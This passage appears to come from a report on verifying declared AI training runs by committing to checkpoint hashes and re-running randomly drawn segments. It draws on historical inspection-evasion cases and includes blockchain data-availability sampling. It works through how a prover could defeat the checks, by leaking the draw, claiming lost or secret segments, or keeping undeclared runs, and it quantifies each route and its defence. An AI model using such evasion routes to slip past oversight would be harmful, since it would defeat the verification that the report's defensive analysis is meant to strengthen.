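An unannounced visit shows only what is at a plant that day. A reactor fuel factory receives uranium cylinders and ships fuel assemblies all year, and many come and go between inspections. If the operator could complete its accounts after learning of a visit, it could correct the entries for items still on site and leave the others false.

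The IAEA's answer is the mailbox, originally a sealed box and later a protected computer, combined with random inspections at short notice:

1. The operator enters each new item in the mailbox by an agreed deadline, for example at the end of each day. The entry gives the item's identity and how much uranium it contains.
2. The operator cannot change or withdraw the entry.
3. It keeps the item available for an agreed number of days.
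4. The inspectors choose their dates at random and announce a visit only shortly before they arrive.
5. They open the mailbox, choose items from the list, and measure them.

The operator must file its entries before it learns whether anyone will check them, which is the closest historical counterpart to committing to a training record before the challenge. The waiting time in step 3 corresponds to keeping the checkpoints until after the draw.

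In the 1990s, the IAEA tested short-notice inspections for six months at Westinghouse's fuel factory in South Carolina. The company made daily entries in a computer mailbox for uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies. Inspectors made eight short-notice visits and measured items of both kinds. The trial showed that a large commercial factory could work this way, but it did not measure how often inspectors would catch cheating. The agency later used short-notice random inspections at fuel factories in Japan.

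The chance of detection depends on how long the operator keeps each item. Suppose inspectors visit on one random day in every 30 and measure everything on the list that is still at the plant. If each item stays for seven days, inspectors have about a 23% chance of catching a single false entry. If there are ten false entries at widely separated times, they have a 93% chance of catching at least one. Keeping items for 14 days would raise the chance for a single entry to 47%, but the plant would need twice as much storage space.

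A training record has two advantages over a mailbox. The prover can keep every checkpoint until the draw, so no segment will have left the site before it can be checked. The prover also hands over only a Merkle root, whereas the mailbox contains the entries themselves. The IAEA chooses its inspection dates alone, and the operator has to trust that they are random. Two rival states can use a public or joint draw instead.

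### A timetable for a training record

The prover could hand over its Merkle root on 1 March and learn on 2 March which 29 segments the verifier will re-run. The verifier's staff could then arrive on 9 March, which would leave a week for travel, safety briefings and moving unrelated secrets out of sight. This advance notice would not help a prover that faked its record before 1 March.

A week's notice becomes dangerous if the commitment has a gap, such as a missing optimizer state, because the prover has a week to exploit it. The two sides can reduce this risk by following the order of steps used in the missile treaties. For example, the verifier announces the visit on 2 March, its staff arrive on 9 March, and a beacon value published four hours later determines which segments they check. The prover still has a week to prepare for the visit, but during that week it does not know which segments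 the verifier will ask for.

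## What inspected parties did when they knew in advance

Treaties deliberately give the inspected side some warning. Governments and companies have sometimes learned more than the rules allowed, through spies, through a contact at the regulator, or by predicting the inspection date from the calendar. How much the advance knowledge helped them depended mainly on what they could still change before the inspectors looked.

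### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, could visit any site without notice. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, describes how Iraq tried to learn where the inspectors would go next. Its agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and listened to the inspectors' radios.

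Iraq also planted spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. One was exposed in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. At a meeting with UNSCOM's chairman, Kamel recognised the interpreter as an agent he had planted himself, according to an account in *Der Spiegel*.

The inspectors' travel arrangements gave Iraq further clues. To reach distant sites by helicopter, inspectors had to give 15 hours' notice so that Iraq could stand down its air defences. They reserved a large block of airspace to hide their destination, but officials who knew of a secret plant inside that block could still guess where they were going. Iraqi escorts could also gain time by arriving late. The former inspector Richard Spertzel told the Washington File (2002) that he had left at 9:30 a.m. instead of 7:30 because the escorts were late.

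Iraq used the time before inspections to move or destroy evidence. In June 1991, IAEA inspectors glimpsed trucks taking giant electromagnets, used to enrich uranium, to an army barracks. Officials kept the inspectors out until the trucks had gone. US satellites tracked the trucks to another base, where the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were leaving. Two weeks before a biological team visited the laboratory at Salman Pak in August, Iraqis tore down the buildings that had housed its fermenters and bulldozed the site. At nuclear sites, they painted floors and poured concrete to defeat sampling. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, satellites sometimes detected Iraqis moving banned items out of the back door while inspectors came in at the front.

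With more notice, inspected parties could clear a site more thoroughly. *Canaries in the Cooling Tower*, a first-hand account of visits to Iraq's presidential sites, describes buildings with no paper in them. Inspectors had copied hard drives on earlier visits, but this time the computers were gone. Iraq had had two months to prepare, after negotiating the visits with the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

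The evidence that Iraq spied on the inspectors is strong. Besides Tucker's account and the exposed interpreter, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) cites a former Iraqi intelligence officer whose branch intercepted the inspectors' communications and recruited spies among them. The officer denied that the aim was to hide weapons.

It is less clear how much Iraq gained from the spying. After 1992, inspectors repeatedly raided suspect sites and found nothing. Tucker blames leaks for several of these failures because someone had obviously cleaned the sites, but some sites may never have held anything illicit. Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam Hussein had decided to eliminate the existing weapons in the summer of 1991 (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). Iraq did keep some production capacity and concealed its biological programme.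 An empty site could therefore mean that Iraq had been warned, or that the inspectors' information was wrong.

Iraq had other reasons to watch the inspectors. Some of the sites they wanted to see belonged to the organisations that protected Saddam. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a *Washington Post* report that US technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. A state that suspects such spying will try to find out what inspectors are doing even if it is obeying the treaty, and it may then learn which sites they plan to inspect.

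### Confidential IAEA documents in Iran

In May 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for the agency's investigators. The newspaper's evidence included papers that Israel had seized from an archive in Tehran.

The IAEA itself made a similar accusation in a report to its member states on 31 May 2025. Reuters, in NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, quotes the agency as saying it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the incident dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). In its official reply, Iran called the report's content, tone and scope "highly objectionable".

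The agency's finding makes it likely that Iran had the documents, but nobody has publicly established how it got them or whether they revealed any inspection dates. The *Journal*'s account suggests that they were useful mainly because they showed Iran what the agency already knew and would ask about.

Iraqi officials had also tried to work out what the inspectors had discovered and admitted only that, so Iraq's declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments. In response, UNSCOM and the IAEA stopped revealing everything they knew. A prover that read a verifier's files could similarly learn which kinds of forgery the verifier can detect.

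### KPMG and the secret list of audits

The accounting firm KPMG received leaked inspection lists in three successive years, each at a different stage of its work. Its US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, checks a sample of the firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm. KPMG admitted what its staff had done in a settlement published as the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US financial markets.)

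The Board had found faults in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it checked in its 2013 inspections. KPMG wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the Board's KPMG inspections. Sweet copied the 2015 list before leaving the Board. The later lists came from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the Board and was angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016, Wada called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients.

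| List | State of the audit papers when KPMG got it | What KPMG staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Locked for all but two audits | Helped audit teams prepare for questions, but apparently changed no papers |
| March 2016 | Audit reports issued, papers still open | Reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested revisions |
| February 2017 | Audits still under way | Warned some audit partners, but a colleague's suspicions ended the scheme before anyone changed the papers |

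In 2016, KPMG was still within the 45 days auditors had to assemble their final files after issuing a report. Senior staff hid the purpose of the review by presenting it as part of routine monitoring of 35 bank audits. That year, the Board made no criticisms of KPMG's work on banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where the firm had often done badly. It cited two of the reviewed audits as examples of good work.

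After the scheme was discovered, the Board inspected ten other banks as replacements and found faults in the loan-loss work at six. If each of the seven banks had faced the same 60% chance of a fault being found, the chance of all seven passing would have been about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it suggests that the leak had a large effect.

The scheme ended because one partner, after receiving a warning in 2017, suspected that the warning came from confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the Board. The improved results had not exposed the scheme. The firm now locks its audit papers within two business days of issuing a report.

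### Warnings in a coal mine

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration blamed the mine's owner, Massey Energy, for letting methane and coal dust build up. The agency also found that staff at the surface had routinely and illegally warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. Dispatchers testified that their superiors had threatened them with consequences if they didn't give these warnings.

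According to the Press Herald, such a warning could give miners from ten minutes to more than an hour, because inspectors had to travel thousands of feet underground. At Upper Big Branch, miners used the time to fix or hide hazards, and managers changed the airflow where the inspectors were going. A crew can redirect air quickly but can hardly clear weeks of accumulated coal dust, so the warnings probably helped the mine hide bad ventilation more than dust.

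Massey officials initially denied giving illegal warnings, but in October 2011 a court convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the practice. The US Department of Labor later reported that the mine's superintendent had admitted conspiring to give advance notice, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspections. The practice is therefore well established, but nobody can say whether unannounced inspections would have prevented the explosion.

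MSHA found illegal warnings in at least two other mines when it carried out special inspections at 57 coal mines two weeks after the disaster, according to ISHN's *Prior notice of federal inspectors on mine property prohibited stresses MSHA bulletin*. At four mines, inspectors later took control of the telephones as soon as they arrived.

### Air pollution on unwatched days

Economists have measured how strongly people normally react to advance knowledge of inspections in settings where inspectors follow a pattern that others can learn. Individual scandals don't show how strong the normal reaction is.

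US counties must keep fine particles in their air below national limits. Many monitoring stations measure these particles only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per station, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the sampling dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such stations between 2001 and 2013. The six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends should even out.

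Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on average on monitored days. The gap rose above 7% when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean. The polluters seem to have cut back mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences for them.

Several comparisons support this explanation. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around monitors for other pollutants that had no legal limit. At 490 stations that closed during the study, the gap disappeared after they closed. Stations that measured every third day showed a gap of less than 0.3%, which could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of a response at some of them.

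The satellite passed over once each morning and measured all the air below it in squares ten kilometres wide, so it couldn't show which factories had cut back. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less, on monitored days. But this changed the timing of only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain only part of the gap.

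Advance notice would be much easier to exploit with a training record. If a verifier re-ran every sixth segment on a published schedule, it would check 166 of the 1,000 segments, almost six times as many as in a random draw of 29. But the prover could fake any of the other 834 without risk.

### Restaurants with an hour's warning

In Las Vegas, health inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other restaurants may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used this pattern to study 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020. The restaurants inspected later in a trip got an average of 84 minutes' warning.

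Makofske compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. They found 26% more faults that staff could correct with a reminder, such as failing to wash their hands, but only 5% more faults that staff couldn't fix the same day, such as inadequate plumbing.

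Inspectors didn't choose the order at random. They might have started with the restaurants they expected to be dirtiest, or become less careful as they got tired. Makofske found similar effects after allowing for each restaurant's previous result, and after leaving out later inspections that began more than an hour into a shift. The difference between quick and slow repairs also fits the idea that staff used the warning to tidy up.

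*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles County, found a smaller effect, with surprise inspections turning up 7.75% more violations. The records gave only the date of each inspection, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant in a building had been inspected first, and so without warning.

During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video at prearranged times. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) reports that the video inspections found 41% fewer violations than before. Because a camera can miss things, Makofske also looked at five violations that inspectors detect with tests in either format. Those fell by 53% relative to kitchens that still had ordinary visits.

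When inspectors returned in person, they found 28% more violations than the average before the pandemic. This suggests that the kitchens, besides cleaning up for a check they could see coming, let their standards slip afterwards. All three studies count only the violations that inspectors found, so none shows how many there were in total.

### Routes of leakage and defences

The inspected side can learn of a check in several ways, and each calls for its own defence.

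| Route | Example | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable schedule | Air monitoring every sixth day | Draw at random, after the record is fixed |
| Insider | Wada at the Board, the interpreter at UNSCOM | Let few people know, or use a public draw |
| Interception or a break-in | Iraq's telephone taps | Draw late, or use a public draw |
| Visible logistics | Helicopter notice, inspectors at a mine's gate | Make the same preparations whichever site is drawn |

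None of these cases is known to involve a break-in to the verifier's computers, although Iran may have got the IAEA's documents that way. The altered random number generator in Juniper's firewalls shows that such an attack is realistic.

Choosing the segments late leaves less time for the list to leak. If the verifier chooses them only after receiving the prover's Merkle root, anyone who copied the verifier's files the day before won't have the list. This fails if the prover can predict the verifier's random-number generator, as someone with the secret key to Dual_EC_DRBG could.

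Limiting how many people know the list of segments matters most if the verifier draws it up early. Suppose 20 staff know the 29 segment numbers before the prover has finalised its record, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, which raises the prover's escape probability from 4.5% to about 22%. If only three people know, the escape probability is about 7%. Doubling the sample to 58 segments would hardly help with 20 people, because the chance of a leak would still be about 18%.

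UNSCOM took similar precautions, though late. It restricted the circulation of its reports, set up secure rooms and had inspectors use call signs on the radio instead of names. Tucker attributes part of the delay to the UN's habit of sharing information freely, which made it slow to accept that Iraq was spying on the inspectors.

**Decoy preparations** hide the target when the verifier can't hide that it is coming. UNSCOM's teams took roundabout routes and reserved more airspace than they needed. If a prover keeps its checkpoints at five data centres, the verifier could send a team to each before every draw, and only the teams at the selected sites would go in. This costs more, but the prover can't tell from the travel bookings which sites will be inspected.

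For restaurants, Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a mall together and having them start in different kitchens at the same time, as Las Vegas has occasionally done. Like taking over a mine's telephones, this prevents the first people to see an inspector from warning the others.

**A public draw** can take the segment numbers from a beacon value that does not exist until after the prover has committed, so someone like Wada in the verifier's office would have no list to leak. The verifier also wouldn't have to investigate its own staff whenever the prover does suspiciously well. But if someone can compute the beacon's values early, the risk of a leak moves from the verifier's staff to the beacon's operators.

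A public draw protects only the random choice among declared segments. The verifier may also want to inspect a building because a satellite image or a defector suggests it contains undeclared chips. The verifier can't choose that building by public lottery, so it still has to protect its information, plans and travel by older methods.

### How far the evidence carries over to a sealed record

KPMG's case is the most similar to a spot check on training records. The audit papers were mostly computer files, the regulator checked a selection of them, and the firm locked them after a deadline. Staff used the leaked list to revise papers that were still open, but there are no known changes to papers that were already locked. However, KPMG controlled the lock and could make exceptions in special circumstances. A prover couldn't make such exceptions if the verifier already had a Merkle root of the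 training records.

The effect sizes from Las Vegas and the Clean Air Act are a poor guide to how much a leak would help a prover. A restaurant with 84 minutes' warning can clean a worktop but not replace its plumbing, so inspectors still find most of the faults. A prover that learns the draw before it commits can repair every faked segment in the sample, but once it has committed it can't repair any, so the timing of a leak matters much more for a digital record than for a kitchen.

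A record can be false even if no one can alter it afterward. At the Upper Big Branch mine, managers kept one set of books for inspectors and another for themselves, and recorded some hazards only in their own. Hashing the official books each evening would have preserved the omissions, which investigators found by comparing the two sets after the explosion. Re-running segments can reveal false entries in a training record, but not a training run that the prover never declared.

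Advance knowledge may also help a prover even when a lock is in place. In 2015, KPMG assigned Sweet to help one audit team prepare for its inspection because the firm believed that good first answers could affect the result. A prover that knew which segments would fail could rehearse a technical explanation before the verifier asked for one. The verifier should therefore set the rules for passing before the check and not let a persuasive engineer change them.

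We can't tell from the known cases how often leaks happen, because if a leak works and nobody talks, the result looks the same as an honest pass. Most of the known leaks were discovered through luck or disaster. The interpreter's cover lasted until a defector happened to recognise him, and the full investigation at Upper Big Branch came only after an explosion.

Iraq is an imperfect guide to inspections between two rival powers because it had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed the inspections. The United States or China could negotiate stricter limits on what inspectors may see. But both have far larger intelligence services than Iraq had, and Iraq put a spy in the room with UNSCOM's chairman. A verifier that keeps a private list of segments should assume that its rival may be able to read it.

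## Deadlines, refusals and lost records

Once both sides know which 29 segments were drawn, the prover has to open them. It can no longer change the record or the draw, but if some of the 29 are fakes, it can claim that a disk failed or that those segments contain military secrets, and open only the rest. A state that withholds its number from a joint draw is hoping for a new draw, whereas this prover only needs the verifier to overlook a few unopened segments.

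### What tolerance costs

Disks do fail, so a verifier may be tempted to excuse a few losses. Suppose the agreement lets the prover leave up to three of the 29 segments unopened. The prover then escapes whenever the draw includes three fakes or fewer, because it can report all of them as lost. If C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n, the chance of drawing exactly j fakes is

C(100, j) × C(900, 29 − j) / C(1,000, 29)

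This gives a 4.5% chance of no fakes, 15% of one, 23.7% of two and 24% of three. These add up to a chance of about 67% that the verifier would accept the false record.

The verifier can count every unopened segment as failed, which brings the escape probability back to 4.5%, or it can excuse some losses and draw more segments to compensate. The last two columns of the table show how often an honest prover would fail with the larger sample if it had lost 1% or 0.1% of its segments at random.

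| Losses excused | Escape probability with 29 draws | Draws that keep it below 5% | Honest failures, 1% lost | Honest failures, 0.1% lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5% | 29 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 19% | 45 | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 43% | 60 | 2.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 67% | 74 | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |

The larger sample is less likely to fail an honest prover, but the verifier has to re-run 7.4% of the training instead of 2.9%, and it sees 45 more segments of the prover's work. If the prover has lost 5% of its segments, even a check that draws 74 segments and excuses three missing ones would fail it about half the time.

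The strict rule is reasonable because an honest prover can make losses very rare. A second copy of the whole petabyte costs about €18,000 at the hard-drive prices Cankaya and colleagues assumed. If each copy loses 1% of its segments independently, both copies of a segment are lost 0.01% of the time, and an honest prover fails 0.3% of strict checks. The copies have to be in different buildings, since one fire could otherwise destroy both.

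A prover that can reproduce its arithmetic to the last bit can also regenerate a missing checkpoint. It can load the checkpoint before the missing one, repeat 2.4 hours of training, and get a file that matches the committed hash, which a cheating prover can't do for a segment it never trained.

Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation already treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. They add that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The verifier could then penalise an unopened segment without having to claim it was fake. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for a refusal to whoever runs the audit.

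### How blockchains check for missing data

Blockchain designers have studied a similar problem under the name data-availability sampling. The producer of a new block publishes a short commitment to it and is supposed to publish the data too. Many users' computers can't download every block in full, so they request a few random pieces and accept the block if all of them arrive. A dishonest producer has a reason to withhold data, because nobody can show that a transaction is invalid without seeing it. *Coded Merkle Tree* (2019) points out that hiding a few hundred bytes may be enough to conceal an invalid transaction, and that random sampling would rarely detect such a small gap.

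Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, solve this with an erasure code, which adds redundant pieces to the data. In the simplest version, k pieces become 2k, any k of which are enough to rebuild the rest. To hide even one byte, the producer has to withhold more than half the pieces, so the chance that ten random requests all succeed is less than 1 in 1,000. Their full scheme arranges the pieces in a square and extends it in both directions. The producer then has to withhold just over a quarter of the extended square, and 15 random requests detect this about 99% of the time.

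The producer can still choose whom to answer. It can send the first users everything they ask for, then stop just before the published pieces would let anyone rebuild the block. Those first users then accept a block that nobody can reconstruct. Al-Bassam and colleagues prevent this by having users send requests anonymously and in random order, so the producer can't tell which requests belong together. *Data Availability Sampling in Ethereum* (2023) also recommends hiding the source of requests, because a producer that answers some computers and ignores others could split the network.

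Another defence is to assume the worst and take more samples. In Ethereum's PeerDAS design (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024, *EIP-7594*), any half of the data's columns is enough to rebuild it. Benedikt and Francesco, in *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions*, consider an attacker that sees every request before deciding what to withhold and whom to deceive. By their formula, if 10,000 computers each request ten of 128 columns, the attacker has less than a one in a billion chance of deceiving 100 of them. It can still deceive a handful whose requests all fall among the columns it publishes.

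Anonymous requests wouldn't help in an inspection, because there is only one verifier and the prover sees all 29 numbers. An erasure code wouldn't expose false checkpoints either, because a prover can encode them as easily as true ones. But it would protect an honest prover's files and make a claim of disk failure harder to believe.

### Why a replacement gives a second chance

The verifier might replace each missing segment with a newly drawn one, so that it still re-runs 29. But about nine in ten new segments are honest, so with up to three replacements the escape probability is 60%, only slightly lower than with three gaps. With unlimited replacements, it is 100%.

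cskiraly, leobago and dryajov, who work on data-availability sampling, liken a fresh sample after a failed one to tossing a coin until you like the result. They propose keeping the old sample and extending it, so that the missing pieces still count. In their setting, tolerance is cheap. To keep the chance of accepting an unrecoverable block below one in a billion, a computer needs 73 pieces if none may be missing, 84 if one may be, and 103 if three may be. Without any tolerance, a block that had lost 1% of its pieces would fail 52% of the time, even though anyone could easily rebuild it.

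They argue that extending the sample doesn't weaken the guarantee because the computer could have started with the larger sample, but that isn't quite right, since the block gets two chances to pass. The difference hardly matters when the target is one in a billion, but it does in the running example. If the verifier draws 29 segments and extends the sample to 45 whenever exactly one is missing, the escape probability is 7.1%. To keep it below 5%, the verifier has to extend the sample to 61, with no further losses allowed.

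### Declaring losses before the draw

Lost records weaken the check much less if the prover has to declare them before it knows which segments are drawn. If the verifier excludes up to ten segments that the prover has listed as lost, a cheating prover will list ten faked segments, but it still escapes only 6% of the time. It escapes 67% of the time if the verifier instead excuses three segments after the draw.

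The verifier can test the list by requesting a few random pieces of every checkpoint after the prover hands over its Merkle root, then checking them against the root. The root must therefore cover individual pieces as well as whole files. If the prover has stored each checkpoint with an erasure code that can rebuild it from any half of its pieces, requesting ten pieces per file would expose an unrecoverable file about 99.9% of the time. At a megabyte per piece, testing 1,000 checkpoints means transferring 10 gigabytes. A fake checkpoint would pass because the test only checks that the file exists, but the prover could no longer claim that the file was lost months ago.

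This leaves only losses between the test and the draw. If disk failures destroy 1% of the segments in a year, the chance that one day's losses include any of the 29 segments is about 0.08%.

The list needs a limit, or a cheater could put all its fake records on it. Claims of secrecy should go on the same list and count towards its limit. The verifier may not need to exempt secret segments if it can re-run them in a sealed environment that reports only whether they passed, which is the minimum output Baker and colleagues describe.

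### Setting the deadline

Ethereum's computers have seconds to decide whether to accept a block. In *PANDAS*, Ascigil, Król and colleagues aim to finish sampling the block's data within four seconds. An inspection of training records can allow more time, enough to deal with slow disks and broken cables.

The start and end files of 29 segments take up about 58 terabytes. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 13 hours, and recomputing a lost checkpoint takes another 2.4 hours. A 24-hour deadline would cover both and leave several hours for repairs.

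The re-runs take longer. Run one after another, the 29 segments need about 70 hours on the original machines, or 29 days on a cluster a tenth of the size. This time should not count against the prover. But the prover should deliver all 29 segments before the first re-run starts, into storage that both sides have sealed. Otherwise it could see how strict the tests are before deciding which other segments to report as lost. It also has to keep the rest of its record until any dispute is over.

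A cheating prover can't repair a committed fake in those 24 hours, but it could prepare an excuse or destroy the records, for example by setting fire to the building that holds them. A shorter deadline would do little to stop selective refusal, because the prover can compare the draw with its list of fakes in a second. It would mainly catch honest provers with slow equipment, so the verifier has to rely on the penalty for unopened segments.

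### When a re-run doesn't match

An opened segment can fail the spot check even when the training run was honest. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, three of 45 honest runs of a mid-sized image classifier failed. The researchers repeated those runs from the same random seeds but gave the verifier a new reference run for setting its tolerance. No honest run failed in two such repeats, which suggests that the verifier's calibration had caused the false alarms. A verifier should therefore recalibrate before accusing anyone.

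The verifier should also rerun the segment several times on the type of chip the prover declared. If the reruns differ from one another about as much as they differ from the record, noise can explain the mismatch. If the reruns agree closely with one another but differ much more from the record, either the record is false or the two sides are running different software. They can check whether their software matches.

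Exact arithmetic removes most of this noise but not hardware faults. Baker and colleagues call such faults very rare, citing studies that found at most one or at most 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. But a run on 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. At the higher rate, about seven segments could contain an error, and 29 draws would have about a 19% chance of including at least one. Error-correcting memory would reduce that chance, but an honest state could still be accused under an agreement that treats any mismatch as cheating.

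The two sides should therefore agree on an error budget in advance, based on trial re-runs of training that both accept as honest. A tolerated mismatch helps a cheat as much as a tolerated loss, so the same table applies. If 0.3% of honest segments fail, a check of 29 segments that allows no failures rejects an honest prover 8% of the time, while a check of 45 that allows one rejects it 0.8% of the time. Losses and mismatches have to share one budget, because a prover allowed one of each can hide two fakes, and the verifier then needs 60 draws.

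### From a mismatch to an accusation

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence. For a training record, they could look like this:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates more closely, for example by drawing another 100 segments from the same committed record.
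3. The prover allows its tests to reveal more than a pass or a fail, and lets more people examine its code.
4. In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

The second step would settle most cases of large-scale fraud. If one of the 29 segments was fake and 99 other fakes remain, another 100 draws would miss all 99 only about once in 87,000 times. If the prover faked only that one segment, the extra draws will find nothing and the dispute will continue. A prover could also spread its cheating over many small, ambiguous incidents, so Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing the penalty with some probability, even when the evidence is incomplete.

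A step that depends on a political decision may never be taken. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but we can't infer that from the lack of requests. A government that requests an inspection has to accuse another state and name a site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has had days to clean up, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim to be innocent.

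Random checks avoid part of this problem because the verifier re-runs 29 segments whether or not it suspects anything. The agreement could also require another 100 draws after any mismatch beyond the error budget, so that neither government would have to request them.
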